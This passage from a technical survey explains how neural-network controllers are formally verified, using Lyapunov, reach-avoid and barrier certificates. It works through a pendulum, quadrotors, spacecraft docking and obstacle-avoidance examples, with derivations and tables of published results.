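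V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the layers of G guarantee that it stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

V is therefore positive away from the origin, and each level set {V ≤ c} contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and is contained in one of radius √(2c)/μ. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the outer ball is four times as wide as the inner one.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli first prove that V falls throughout the training box, except in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They then extend the proof outward one ring at a time, without retraining, until it fails on a ring. To rule out jumps beyond the verified box, they compute a larger box that contains every state reachable from it in one step, and choose c below the lowest value of V between the two boxes.

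On the pendulum with the strong motor, the structured network gave an average region of 132 before the expansion and 821 after it. A plain quadratic V gave 60 and 324. Training and verification together took just over four minutes, and the first candidate passed verification in all five runs. Another design, a network convex in its inputs, failed in one of five runs.

On the path-following car, the quadratic V gave a larger certified region after the expansion than the structured network did, averaging 55.8 against 24.2. A more flexible function can therefore give a smaller region, perhaps because it fits the training box closely but extrapolates poorly outside it. In a single test, tightening ν to 1 enlarged the pendulum region to 1,511. Both systems have only two state variables, so the advantage may not carry over to the quadrotor, for which Yang and Shi already use a quadratic V.

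### How small the certified regions are

The lidar quadrotor's volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ makes the region seem smaller in each dimension than it is, because a volume in eight dimensions multiplies eight small numbers. An ellipsoid with this volume and the proportions of the box would reach 72% of the way to each wall, compared with 38% for Yang and colleagues. This means about 7 centimetres instead of 4 in height, and about 26 degrees instead of 14 in tilt.

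The same calculation helps interpret the result for the ordinary quadrotor. Shi and colleagues enlarge the box to a tilt of 180 degrees, and their region fills 1% of it. An ellipsoid that touches every wall of a six-dimensional box fills 8%. An ellipsoid with the volume of their region would reach about 70% of the way to each wall, or half a metre in position.

These regions are still small for a real drone, and the lidar box itself allows only 10 centimetres of height error. A certified region is a lower limit on the set of states from which the policy recovers. Yang and colleagues found in simulation that their lidar policy also recovered from most states in the box outside the certified region. Recovery from those states is not guaranteed, so a designer who needs a guarantee must either keep the drone inside S or certify a larger region.

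### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

Because V hardly falls near the equilibrium, the bounds have to be tightest there, so Yang and colleagues make the verifier split the box at the equilibrium. According to Li and colleagues, Yang's group also leaves a small rectangle around it unchecked. A proof that omits this rectangle does not cover steps that start inside it, and in principle one of them could leave S.

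For safety, the verifier only has to show that every step from the rectangle ends in S. These steps end close to the equilibrium, far from the edge of S, so the check has a large margin. Passing it proves that S is invariant, but the system may still circle near the equilibrium forever. Ledesma Martin and Pauli accept this limit and claim only "practical stability" for their results.

The continuous-time conditions avoid the problem by using a level set, {V ≤ c₁}, as the hole. This set is invariant, so the system stays in it after entering. Li and colleagues report that the set takes up less than 0.1% of the region in all their systems. For a smooth policy, a classical test on the linearised system can often prove convergence in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but one must also show that this neighbourhood contains the hole.

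### Splitting in many dimensions

Cutting each side of a box into ten parts gives 100 pieces in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. The verifier's work on the models of Shi and colleagues grew similarly. After loading the training boxes, the verifier examined 12 more pieces for the pendulum with the strong motor, 154 million for the quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar version.

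Uneven splitting helps a great deal because the verifier can use much finer pieces where the conditions are hard to prove. A uniform grid with 154 million pieces in six dimensions would have only about 23 cells along each side. Certified training also reduces the number of splits, and Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the signs of neurons as well as states. But none of these techniques changes the trend. The earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compare handled at most four state variables, and the largest proof here covers eight.

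### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but graphics processors usually run neural networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If the computed bound is −10⁻⁹, the true bound may therefore be slightly above zero. A rigorous program would round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, which standard deep-learning software does not do.

The factor 1 − κ gives some protection. Suppose that rounding and tolerances together add an error of at most δ, so that the verifier has really shown only

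V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + δ.

For any x in S, V(x') is then less than ρ − κρ + δ, which is at most ρ as long as δ ≤ κρ. One code example in the tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and accepts violations of up to δ = 10⁻⁶. With ρ = 1, the value that Shi and colleagues use, the error could be 100,000 times larger before it affected this part of the invariance proof. However, even the smaller error weakens the convergence guarantee. V is certain to fall only while it is above δ/κ, so the proof guarantees convergence only to the region where V ≤ 10⁻⁵. For a quadratic V, this region extends about 0.3% of the way from the equilibrium to the edge of the level set.

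The requirement that x' stay in B has no such margin. A designer can add one by requiring x' to lie slightly inside the boundary of B, though this may need a smaller ρ. Rechecking the final pieces with outward rounding would remove the doubt altogether. dReal already rounds outward, but it could not handle even the cart and pole in continuous time.

Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. An earlier method, discrete-time neural Lyapunov control, was reported to have produced a verified controller for the take-off and landing drone, whose state has six numbers. The check was meant to skip only states in which all six were within 0.1 of zero, about a millionth of the box. Yang and colleagues discovered that the code skipped every state in which at least one number was that small, which left 47% of the box unchecked. After the method's developers corrected the mistake, their training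 no longer succeeded on this drone. Shi and colleagues later certified the same system, which is the drone in the table, with their own method.

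## Spacecraft docking: reaching a goal while staying safe

The quadrotor's Lyapunov functions proved that the drone approaches a hover point. Many tasks instead require the system to enter a goal region without passing through an unsafe state. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, learn and verify functions that prove the system reaches the goal and stays safe on the way. They test this on a spacecraft controlled by a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes.

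### From staying safe to arriving

A reach-avoid task specifies starting states, goal states and unsafe states. A policy solves it if every trajectory from a starting state reaches a goal state and never enters an unsafe state. An invariant proves that trajectories stay safe, but not that they reach the goal. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, a system that starts at 2 never leaves the invariant [−2, 2], but it also never reaches a goal such as |x| ≤ 0.1.

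Mandal and colleagues therefore look for a function V, with constants α > β and ε > 0, that meets three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x.
2. V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
3. V(x) − V(x') ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x' is the next state.

Such a function is a reach-avoid certificate. V starts at or below β and decreases at every step until the system reaches the goal. V therefore stays below α, so the system never enters an unsafe state on the way.

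V also cannot fall forever. Let ψ be the lowest value that V takes anywhere. After t steps from non-goal states, V is at most β − tε, and it is at least ψ, so

t ≤ (β − ψ)/ε.

The system must reach the goal within that many steps.

In the one-dimensional example, let V = |x|, with starting states |x| ≤ 1.5 and goal |x| ≤ 0.1. When |x| is between 0.1 and 1, a step halves it, so V falls by at least 0.05; when |x| is between 1 and 1.5, V falls by at least 0.25. With β = 1.5, ψ = 0 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 30 steps. The slowest trajectory, 1.5, 1.25, 0.875, 0.4375, 0.219, 0.109, 0.055, takes only six. A function that counts the remaining steps would give the exact limit because it falls by 1 each step, but computing it means following every trajectory.

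The fixed minimum drop is essential. Suppose the goal is x ≤ 1 and each step halves the distance to 1. From x = 2, the system moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. V = x falls at every step, but the system never reaches the goal.

Condition 3 exempts goal states, so a step from the goal may leave {V ≤ β}, and the set need not be an inductive invariant. It becomes one if the system stops when it reaches the goal. That assumption is reasonable for two spacecraft that latch together, but a drone that has to remain in its goal region would need a further proof.

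### The spacecraft

A small craft, the deputy, has to dock with another, the chief, which stays at the origin. The deputy's state consists of its position (x, y) and its velocity. Its mass m is 12 kilograms, and its thrusters deliver forces F₁ and F₂ of up to 1 newton along each axis. The equations of motion are

d²x/dt² = 2n · dy/dt + 3n²x + F₁/m,
d²y/dt² = −2n · dx/dt + F₂/m,

where n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief orbits, about one orbit every 102 minutes. The goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres around the chief. The deputy must also obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

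speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance,

in metres per second and metres. At 10 metres the limit is 0.22 metres per second. Three seconds of full thrust along one axis would take a resting deputy past it.

Docking was easier to learn than obeying the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs for each of several networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. One with two layers of 32 neurons docked in every run but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them. The networks that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average. A verifier that followed a whole trajectory would need a copy of the network for every step, making the problem far too large for the exact verifiers they were considering.

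The group also tried other ways to prove arrival. One method divides the states into small cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some step leads there. If the arrows form no cycle and never lead out of the region, every trajectory arrives. But a slow spacecraft can stay in the same cell for a step, which creates a cycle even when the policy docks. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper, reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee. The researchers did prove arrival with k-induction, which reasons about k consecutive steps at a time, after they adapted the training to it.

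### Training with fixed values

The policy has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and the certificate has two of 30 each. Mandal and colleagues chose the smallest networks for which training still succeeded in reasonable time.

Mandal and colleagues also use a method they call filtering, which calls the certificate network only for states outside the goal and the unsafe set. Simple formulas describe both sets, so a wrapper checks them first and returns V = −10 in the goal and V = 1.2 in the unsafe set. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, condition 2 then holds automatically. The low value in the goal makes condition 3 easier to meet for steps that arrive there. The verifier must still show that no step from a state with V ≤ β enters the unsafe set.

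After ordinary reinforcement learning has produced a first policy, counterexample-guided training adjusts the policy and V together. The loss is

L = mean of ReLU(V(x) − β + δ₁) over starting states
 + 10 · mean of ReLU(V(x') − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over other states with V(x) ≤ β,

where the second mean leaves out goal and unsafe states. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ add a margin. Training asks for a drop of 0.0001 per step, although the verifier checks only for ε = 0.0000001. The verifier is Marabou, which gives exact answers for networks built from ReLUs and linear operations. For each violation it finds, the learner adds several nearby points to the samples, so that training corrects a neighbourhood and not just a single state.

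Because ε is so small, the proven time limit is useless in practice. If V never falls below −10, the limit is 11/0.0000001, or 110 million steps. At one second per step, that is about three and a half years, while simulated dockings take around a minute. The certificate proves that the deputy will arrive, but not that it will arrive before the fuel runs out.

### Joining certificates

A single certificate has to guide the deputy all the way from the edge of the starting region to the dock. Mandal and colleagues divide the journey into stages, each with its own policy and certificate:

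1. Choose a small starting region around the dock. Train and verify a policy π₀ and a certificate V₀ that bring the deputy from there to the dock.
2. Choose a larger starting region. Train and verify π₁ and V₁, using as their goal the dock together with all states where V₀ ≤ β₀.
3. Continue outward, using the set where Vᵢ₋₁ ≤ βᵢ₋₁, together with the dock, as the goal for πᵢ, until the starting region is as large as required.

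In flight, the deputy begins with the policy for the smallest region that contains its starting state. When it reaches that policy's goal, it switches to the policy for the next region inward.

The handover is safe because condition 3 for Vᵢ₋₁ applies at every non-goal state with Vᵢ₋₁ ≤ βᵢ₋₁, whether or not it is a starting state. The deputy is at rest in every starting state but moving at a handover, so it would have to stop first if πᵢ₋₁ could take over only from its own starting states.

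Each stage must also avoid every state that is unsafe in the whole task, but an inner stage may avoid more states. For a starting square that extends *a* metres from the dock along each axis, the researchers count any position more than *a* + 1 metres away along either axis as unsafe. The inner policies therefore need no guarantee about distant positions. The last stage must use the full starting region and exactly the original unsafe set. The deputy only switches inward, so the total number of steps is at most the sum of the stages' step limits.

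Each outer stage is easier to learn than the whole journey because its goal is larger and closer. Its certificate has to fall only in the zone outside that goal, so a small network can represent it. The verification problem also stays about the same size as stages are added, because checking stage i requires only πᵢ, Vᵢ and the previous certificate, which describes the goal. Mandal and colleagues could have made the goal larger still by letting the deputy aim for any of the earlier sets, but each stage would then have added another network to the check.

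The method doesn't choose the regions. The researchers picked them by hand and leave a general rule to future work.

### How often the training succeeded

Mandal and colleagues ran each training task five times with a limit of 12 hours per run, on computers with eight processor cores. The table gives the number of runs that produced a verified certificate and the average time of those runs. The first column is the distance from the dock to the edge of the starting square along each axis. For sequences, the time is the average for the last stage plus the time of the fastest run of each earlier stage.

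| Start, up to | Single, no filter | Single, filtered | Sequence | Starting regions in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 (3.0 h) | 5 of 5 (1.4 h) | – | – |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 h) | – | – |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 h) | 5 of 5 (2.6 h) | 2, 3 |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.8 h) | 3, 4 |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.0 h) | 3, 5 |
| 7 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (2.8 h) | 3, 5, 7 |
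| 9 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (4.4 h) | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (7.7 h) | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |

With a single certificate, filtering raised the number of successes from 1 to 12 out of 25. Joining certificates then extended the starting region from 3 metres to 11, making its area 13 times as large. The researchers tested 16 sequences, and the last stage succeeded in all 80 runs.

The sequence for 11 metres took 5.7 hours at best, but this assumes running five attempts at every stage in parallel and keeping the first success. Its first stage, for 3 metres, failed in three of five attempts. A sequence that began with the more reliable 2-metre certificate reached 10 metres in 5.0 hours at best.

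### What the researchers simplified

The docking task comes from a published benchmark in which the deputy starts 150 metres away. At 2 metres per stage, extending the proof from 11 metres to 150 would take about 70 more stages.

The distance is also so short that, within the verified region, the orbital terms contribute less than 1% of the acceleration a thruster can produce. The deputy therefore moves almost as it would in empty space, and the proof barely tests orbital mechanics. The equations, which come from the benchmark, are a linear approximation of orbital motion that leaves out rotation, sensor errors and thruster errors. Because they are linear, the state after each time step has an exact formula, so the verifier does not have to approximate the plant any further.

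Most of the other changes made the problem piecewise linear, as Marabou requires. According to the extended version of the paper, the researchers replaced the benchmark network's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and reduced its hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20. They removed two inputs, the deputy's speed and the current speed limit, because both depend nonlinearly on the state. They also changed the reward to discourage spiral approaches, which are hard to verify. The proof therefore applies to a policy designed for verification, not to the benchmark's original policy.

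Two of the changes make the result stronger than the original requirement. One replaces the benchmark's circular goal with a square inside it, so a deputy that reaches the square has docked by the original definition. The other replaces the square roots in the speed limit with straight-sided approximations that overestimate speed and underestimate distance, so a deputy that obeys the approximate limit also obeys the real one. With 16 directions, for example, the speed estimate is at most 2% too high.

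The certificate checks the speed limit only at the ends of time steps, but with one-second steps, any violation in between would be less than a millimetre per second. Under constant thrust, the velocity changes almost along a straight line, so the speed during a step can hardly exceed the larger of the speeds at its two ends. The limit also varies by only about 0.002 metres per second for each metre of distance.

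### Disturbances and larger distances

The original certificates assume that the next state is exactly the predicted one. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, strengthen condition 3 to

V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every state y within δ of the predicted next state.

The deputy then still docks safely if a disturbance changes each state variable by up to δ at every step. One way to do this is to limit how steep V is. If V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, a disturbance can raise it by at most Lδ. A certificate that normally drops by ε therefore still drops as long as δ < ε/L.

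This argument has a gap when V has a fixed value in the goal, because V then jumps at the goal's edge. A disturbance could keep a deputy that was about to enter the goal outside it, where V is much higher. Wang and colleagues therefore use Marabou to check the strengthened condition directly. Limiting the steepness raised the largest verified δ from 0.0094 to 0.0172. In simulations with worst-case disturbances of 0.03, the policy trained this way docked safely in every run, while the ordinary one did so in 41% of runs.

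They also trained with a much larger drop, ε = 0.01. If V again stays above −10, the time limit without disturbances falls from years to 1,100 steps, or about 18 minutes. But the problem is no larger, with four state variables in the model and 20 neurons per layer in the policy. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* extends the approach to groups of interacting agents by replacing one check of the whole group with smaller checks that each involve a single agent's policy.

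For a docking model with six state variables, *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) trains a network to estimate the states from which a spacecraft can dock without a collision, then uses that estimate to steer it. The craft docked in 99.94% of 10,000 simulated runs. One run ended in a collision and five ran out of time, so no reach-avoid certificate could cover all the sampled starting states under this policy. In a separate comparison, a controller that repeatedly planned a short way ahead succeeded in only 66.6% of runs.

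Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, prove docking from far away without a certificate function. Their deputy starts with x and y each between 70 and 120 metres and may already be moving. They follow the reachable set for more than 850 one-second steps, until every part of it has entered the same 0.7-metre square. A proof over finitely many steps is enough because no trajectory is then left to follow. The proof also covers the speed between steps.

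Their policies make such a long calculation possible because each one divides the states into cells and applies a single fixed action throughout a cell, so the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output. The competition tools described in the maze section did have to bound the output of an ordinary network. They only had to prove that the craft obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds, and none proved it for the full starting region. The cell-based policies earned almost as much reward in simulation as the ordinary network.

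When the reachable set breaks the speed limit, the method of Kresse and colleagues changes the action in the cells responsible. If no action there helps, it goes back a step and tries there. It then repeats the proof for the changed policy. Of the three policies tested, one passed unchanged and another needed new actions in five cells. The third, which originally obeyed the limit in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region, passed after changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Repair and proof together took between 15 minutes and 1.1 hours.

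## Obstacle avoidance in continuous time: checking a neural barrier function

The docking certificate had to fall at every step until the spacecraft arrived. A vehicle that only has to avoid an obstacle needs less. If it moves continuously, its barrier function B only has to meet Nagumo's condition on the boundary, which for the closed-loop velocity v(x) = f(x, π(x)) reads

∇B(x) · v(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

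Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, test their verifier on a drone that flies at speed 1 past a round obstacle of radius 0.2. Its state is its position (x, y) and its heading φ, and a fixed rule steers it:

dx/dt = sin φ, dy/dt = cos φ,
dφ/dt = −sin φ + 3(x sin φ + y cos φ)/(0.5 + x² + y²).

One unit in front of the obstacle and heading straight for it, the drone turns at 2 radians per unit of time.

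When B is a neural network, the condition is hard to check for two reasons. No simple formula describes the surface B = 0, so the verifier has to find it. And if the network uses ReLUs, B has no gradient at some states on that surface.

### A diamond with four edges

A small example shows both problems. Take

B(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1.

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this is a network with four ReLUs. The set {B ≤ 0} is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The closed loop is

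dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − a·x₁,

which pulls the state towards the origin while turning it at a rate set by the constant a.

In the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, B = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). On the edge x₁ + x₂ = 1, B therefore changes at the rate

(−x₁ + a·x₂) + (−x₂ − a·x₁) = −1 + a(x₂ − x₁).

Along this edge, x₂ − x₁ runs from −1 to 1, so the highest rate is −1 + |a|. A quarter turn changes neither the diamond nor the motion, so the other edges give the same result.

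At the corner (0, 1) the velocity is (a, −1). A state starting there stays in the diamond only if it crosses neither of the edges that meet at the corner, which requires a ≤ 1 and −a ≤ 1. The diamond is therefore invariant exactly when |a| ≤ 1.

The candidate fails for a = 1.5 because B increases over time from points on the sixth of each edge nearest one of its corners. A system that starts at (0, 1) is at about (0.135, 0.895) after 0.1 time units, where B is 0.03, and it returns to the diamond after about 0.28 time units.

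The system may still be safe. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², decreases at a rate of twice its own value whatever the value of a, because the turning terms cancel. The unit disc is therefore invariant for every a, and it contains the diamond. If the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.3 around (1, 1), it lies outside the unit disc, so no trajectory from the diamond touches it.

A network with more ReLUs could also describe a better set. A regular polygon with n sides is invariant under this motion if |a| ≤ cot(π/n), which is 1 for the diamond and 2.41 for an octagon. The octagon would prove safety at a = 1.5, but a verifier would have to check twice as many edges.

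### Where the gradient is missing

A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides. Within each region, every ReLU stays either on or off, so B is a linear function w·x + b with gradient w. The gradient can jump where regions meet.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the theorem behind the usual gradient test requires a continuously differentiable B. Applying the test everywhere, with the derivative of a ReLU treated as a step function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, can therefore give a wrong result. For example, the network B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its boundary is at x = 0. If the derivative of a ReLU at 0 is set to 0, as is usual in deep-learning software, the computed gradient of B at 0 is also 0. The test then passes for any motion, even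 dx/dt = 1, which carries the state out of {B ≤ 0}.

Another option is to smooth the network. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, replace each ReLU in the barrier function by

0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001),

which is 0.01 at z = 0 and approaches the ReLU on both sides. The diamond's function becomes √(x₁² + 0.0004) + √(x₂² + 0.0004) − 1. Its level set has rounded corners and stays invariant for |a| up to about 1.19. But the function is no longer linear in pieces, so a verifier cannot use the simple geometry of the regions.

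Keeping the ReLUs requires a correct test for corners, including those that point into the safe region, as an obstacle's corners can. Suppose the diamond is now the obstacle, so that B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and the safe region is outside it. A vehicle at the tip (0, 1) with velocity (1, −0.5) passes over the right-hand edge and stays outside. But a vehicle just to the left of the tip, with almost the same velocity, enters the obstacle. The outside of the diamond is therefore not invariant, even though the vehicle at the tip does not enter the obstacle.

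A tangent cone describes the permitted directions at a boundary point. The Bouligand cone contains the directions that stay in the set, to first order, from that point alone, so it includes the velocity at the tip but excludes the velocities at neighbouring points. The Clarke cone also requires the direction to work from all nearby points of the set, so it excludes the velocity at the tip too. If the velocity field has no sudden jumps or infinitely steep changes, testing with either cone gives the same result for the set as a whole.

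### An exact check for ReLU networks

Ren and colleagues use the Clarke cone, which leads to a simple rule. The set {B ≤ 0} is invariant exactly when

w · v(x) ≤ 0

for every region that the boundary cuts through or follows along a whole face, and for every boundary state x in that region, including those on the region's own edges. A corner then needs no separate treatment, because it belongs to each of the regions that meet there. The rule assumes that B is 0 only on the boundary of the set, which rules out networks that are flat at 0 over a whole area.

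Zhang and colleagues published an exact condition based on the Bouligand cone in 2023. It requires a separate check for every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. Ten regions that share a point form 1,023 combinations, but the new rule needs at most ten checks. The older condition also contains strict inequalities, which numerical optimisers cannot handle exactly. If they are relaxed, the method can prove invariance but can't refute it.

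The new algorithm has three steps:

1. Take a starting state and an unsafe state, and repeatedly halve the line between them, keeping the half on which B changes sign. Interval bounds then show which ReLUs are on or off near the crossing, and the algorithm tries both settings for any that remain undecided. This gives a first region on the boundary.
2. For each face of the region, solve a linear program to find out whether the boundary reaches it. If so, add the neighbouring regions that the boundary also passes through. Repeat until no new region appears.
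3. In each region, look for a boundary state where w · v is positive.

For the diamond, the line from the origin to (1, 1) leads the search to the first quadrant. The search then spreads across the axes to the other three quadrants and stops. It finds the whole boundary if the boundary is connected. If the boundary has several separate parts, the search follows one, which is enough if that part encloses all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

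The third step is a linear program if the closed loop is linear, so the answer is exact. For other systems, a numerical optimiser first looks for a violation, and any violation it finds refutes the candidate. If it finds none, the SMT solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. dReal's proofs are sound, but it may instead report a possible violation within its numerical tolerance, in which case the check is inconclusive.

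Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 invariant and refuted the other seven. The 2023 method proved five, all for the two-dimensional system, and returned no answer or ran out of memory on the other 19. The new method was 1.3 to 6.2 times faster on those five networks. The table shows the largest networks with one and with two hidden layers for each system.

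| System | Variables | Hidden neurons | Regions on the boundary | Finding the regions | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | 188 | 205 s | 205 s | refuted |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 348 | 772 s | 774 s | refuted |
| Complex | 3 | 96 | 2,584 | 416 s | 470 s | proved |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 5.1 h | 5.5 h | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 2.8 h | 2.8 h | proved |
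| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | 6.3 h | 6.3 h | refuted |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 5.2 h | 5.5 h | proved |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 8.6 h | 8.6 h | refuted |

Finding the regions takes almost all the time. For the last network, it took more than eight hours, and the search for a violation then took 13 seconds. Checking each region as soon as it was found might have refuted this candidate much earlier.

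All four systems are safe. Each starts within 0.2 of the origin, and the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point whose coordinates are all 3. In Complex and Decay, every variable shrinks towards zero. In Arch3, the distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = r(1 − r²), so it never passes 1. In Linear4d, the box with sides at ±0.2 is invariant. The seven refuted networks, like the diamond at a = 1.5, therefore failed as candidates even though the systems are safe. A person could prove these systems safe with a ball or a box, so the experiments test how well the method checks a complicated candidate.

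None of the four systems contains a neural policy. The rule would still hold with a ReLU policy in the loop, but the optimiser and dReal would then have to handle the policy's network in every region.

### Bounds on the gradient

An exact check requires a piecewise linear network. Vertovec and colleagues instead compute guaranteed bounds, which also work for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They cover the state space with simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and bound B, its gradient and the velocity on each one.

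For a network with one hidden layer, B(x) = Σ cⱼσ(zⱼ) + c₀ with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, the gradient is

∇B(x) = Σ cⱼσ′(zⱼ)wⱼ.

Ordinary bound propagation encloses the activation σ between two straight lines. Here the verifier must also enclose the derivative σ′ this way. For a ReLU whose input may have either sign, it must allow any slope between 0 and 1. For tanh, the slope varies smoothly, and the lines fit more tightly as the pieces of the state space shrink.

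In a deeper network the gradient contains products of slopes from different layers, and the final condition multiplies the gradient by the velocity. Vertovec and colleagues bound each product with a method known as McCormick relaxation. Suppose p lies between p₀ and p₁, and q between q₀ and q₁. Then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right side is linear in p and q. The other combinations of limits give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. For example, if p is between 1 and 2 and q is between 3 and 4, the first bound gives 5 at the midpoint, where the true product is 5.25. Halving both ranges reduces the largest possible error to a quarter.

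The verifier doesn't have to locate the surface B = 0, because it checks a condition throughout the set. For a system whose action is already fixed, the condition is

dB/dt ≤ −αB wherever B ≤ 0,

where α is a positive constant, 1 in the experiments. On the boundary this is Nagumo's condition. Inside, it lets B rise, but more slowly as B approaches 0. This is stricter than invariance requires, so a set may fail only because B rises too fast deep inside it.

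On each simplex, the bounds either prove the conditions, prove that a state violates them, or are too loose to decide. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the simplex in two at its longest edge and tries again. A proven violation can serve as a counterexample for training, but the set may still be invariant even if it violates this stricter condition.

The new method verified tanh networks for six benchmarks with two to four state variables. Five took between 1.7 seconds and 2.4 minutes, and the sixth took 36 minutes and about three million simplices. dReal also succeeded on two benchmarks but took more than 300 times as long. It timed out on two others. One of these used a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, which the new method verified in 145 seconds. There is no dReal result for the remaining two. The experiments ran on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory.

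The amount of splitting depends less on network size here than it does in the exact method. The network with 512 neurons needed 9,142 simplices, while one with 128 neurons, on another benchmark, needed 25,446. Most of the small simplices were in places where B or the margin in the condition was close to zero. As in the maze, bounds need a margin. The diamond at a = 1 has none, because the rate of B reaches 0 at the corners. The exact method would prove the diamond invariant with four linear programs, whereas a method that uses slightly loose bounds could keep splitting near the corners forever.

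The proof for the drone covers only the box of states that the verifier examined, in which x and y lie between −2 and 2 and the heading is within 90 degrees of straight ahead. In this box y can never decrease and the drone cannot hover, so it always leaves eventually. The conditions allow it to leave, whereas those for the quadrotor required the next state to stay in the box. A drone that starts in the set will therefore not hit the obstacle before it leaves the box.

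### Training until the loss is zero

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train on guaranteed bounds from the start, as certified training did for the quadrotor. Their loss is

L = max(0, ε − b) + max(0, s) + Σ max(0, rᵢ + ε).

Here b is a lower bound on B over the unsafe states, s is an upper bound on B over the starting states, and ε is a small positive number. The program covers the surface B = 0 with pieces, and rᵢ is an upper bound on dB/dt over the i-th piece. If L is 0, the bounds computed in training prove that all the conditions hold. For the quadrotor, training left some boxes unproved, and a verifier had to split them to complete the proof.

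The surface moves whenever training changes the network, so the program has to enclose it again in every round by splitting the state space, discarding the pieces on which B cannot be 0, and trimming the rest.

Each piece is a zonotope, the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding vectors from a fixed list, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. Unlike boxes, zonotopes can be slanted. The diamond's first edge is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single vector (0.5, −0.5). At the point on this edge with weight β, the rate of B is −1 − aβ, which is at most −0.5 for a = 0.5. A single upright box around this edge would include the origin, where the formula for the rate gives 0, so the box's loss could not reach zero.

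Because of the ε in the last term, the loss can be zero only if B strictly decreases on the boundary. The diamond at a = 1 cannot reach zero loss, although it is invariant, so a positive loss does not refute a candidate.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 benchmarks with ten random initial networks each, and all 130 runs produced a proof. They compared it with three other tools. SynNBC and PRoTECT handle only polynomial systems and failed on at least six benchmarks each. FOSSIL, which uses counterexample-guided training, came closest to matching it. The table gives average times for nine of the benchmarks.

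| Benchmark | Variables | Hidden neurons, set-based | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Barriers | 2 | 10 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | 10 of 10 |
| Darboux | 2 | 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 9 of 10 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 8 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 10 of 10 |
| Exponential | 2 | 5 + 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 10 of 10 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| Peruffo | 4 | none | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 10 of 10 |
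| Peruffo | 6 | none | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 7 of 10 |
| Peruffo | 8 | none | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 8 of 10 |
| Ratschan | 9 | none | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 10 of 10 |

The results in higher dimensions are weaker evidence than they look, because the network for every system with more than three state variables is a single linear layer. B is then a linear function with a flat boundary and the same gradient everywhere, so the difficulties described in this section disappear. FOSSIL was faster on three of the five benchmarks that used hidden layers.

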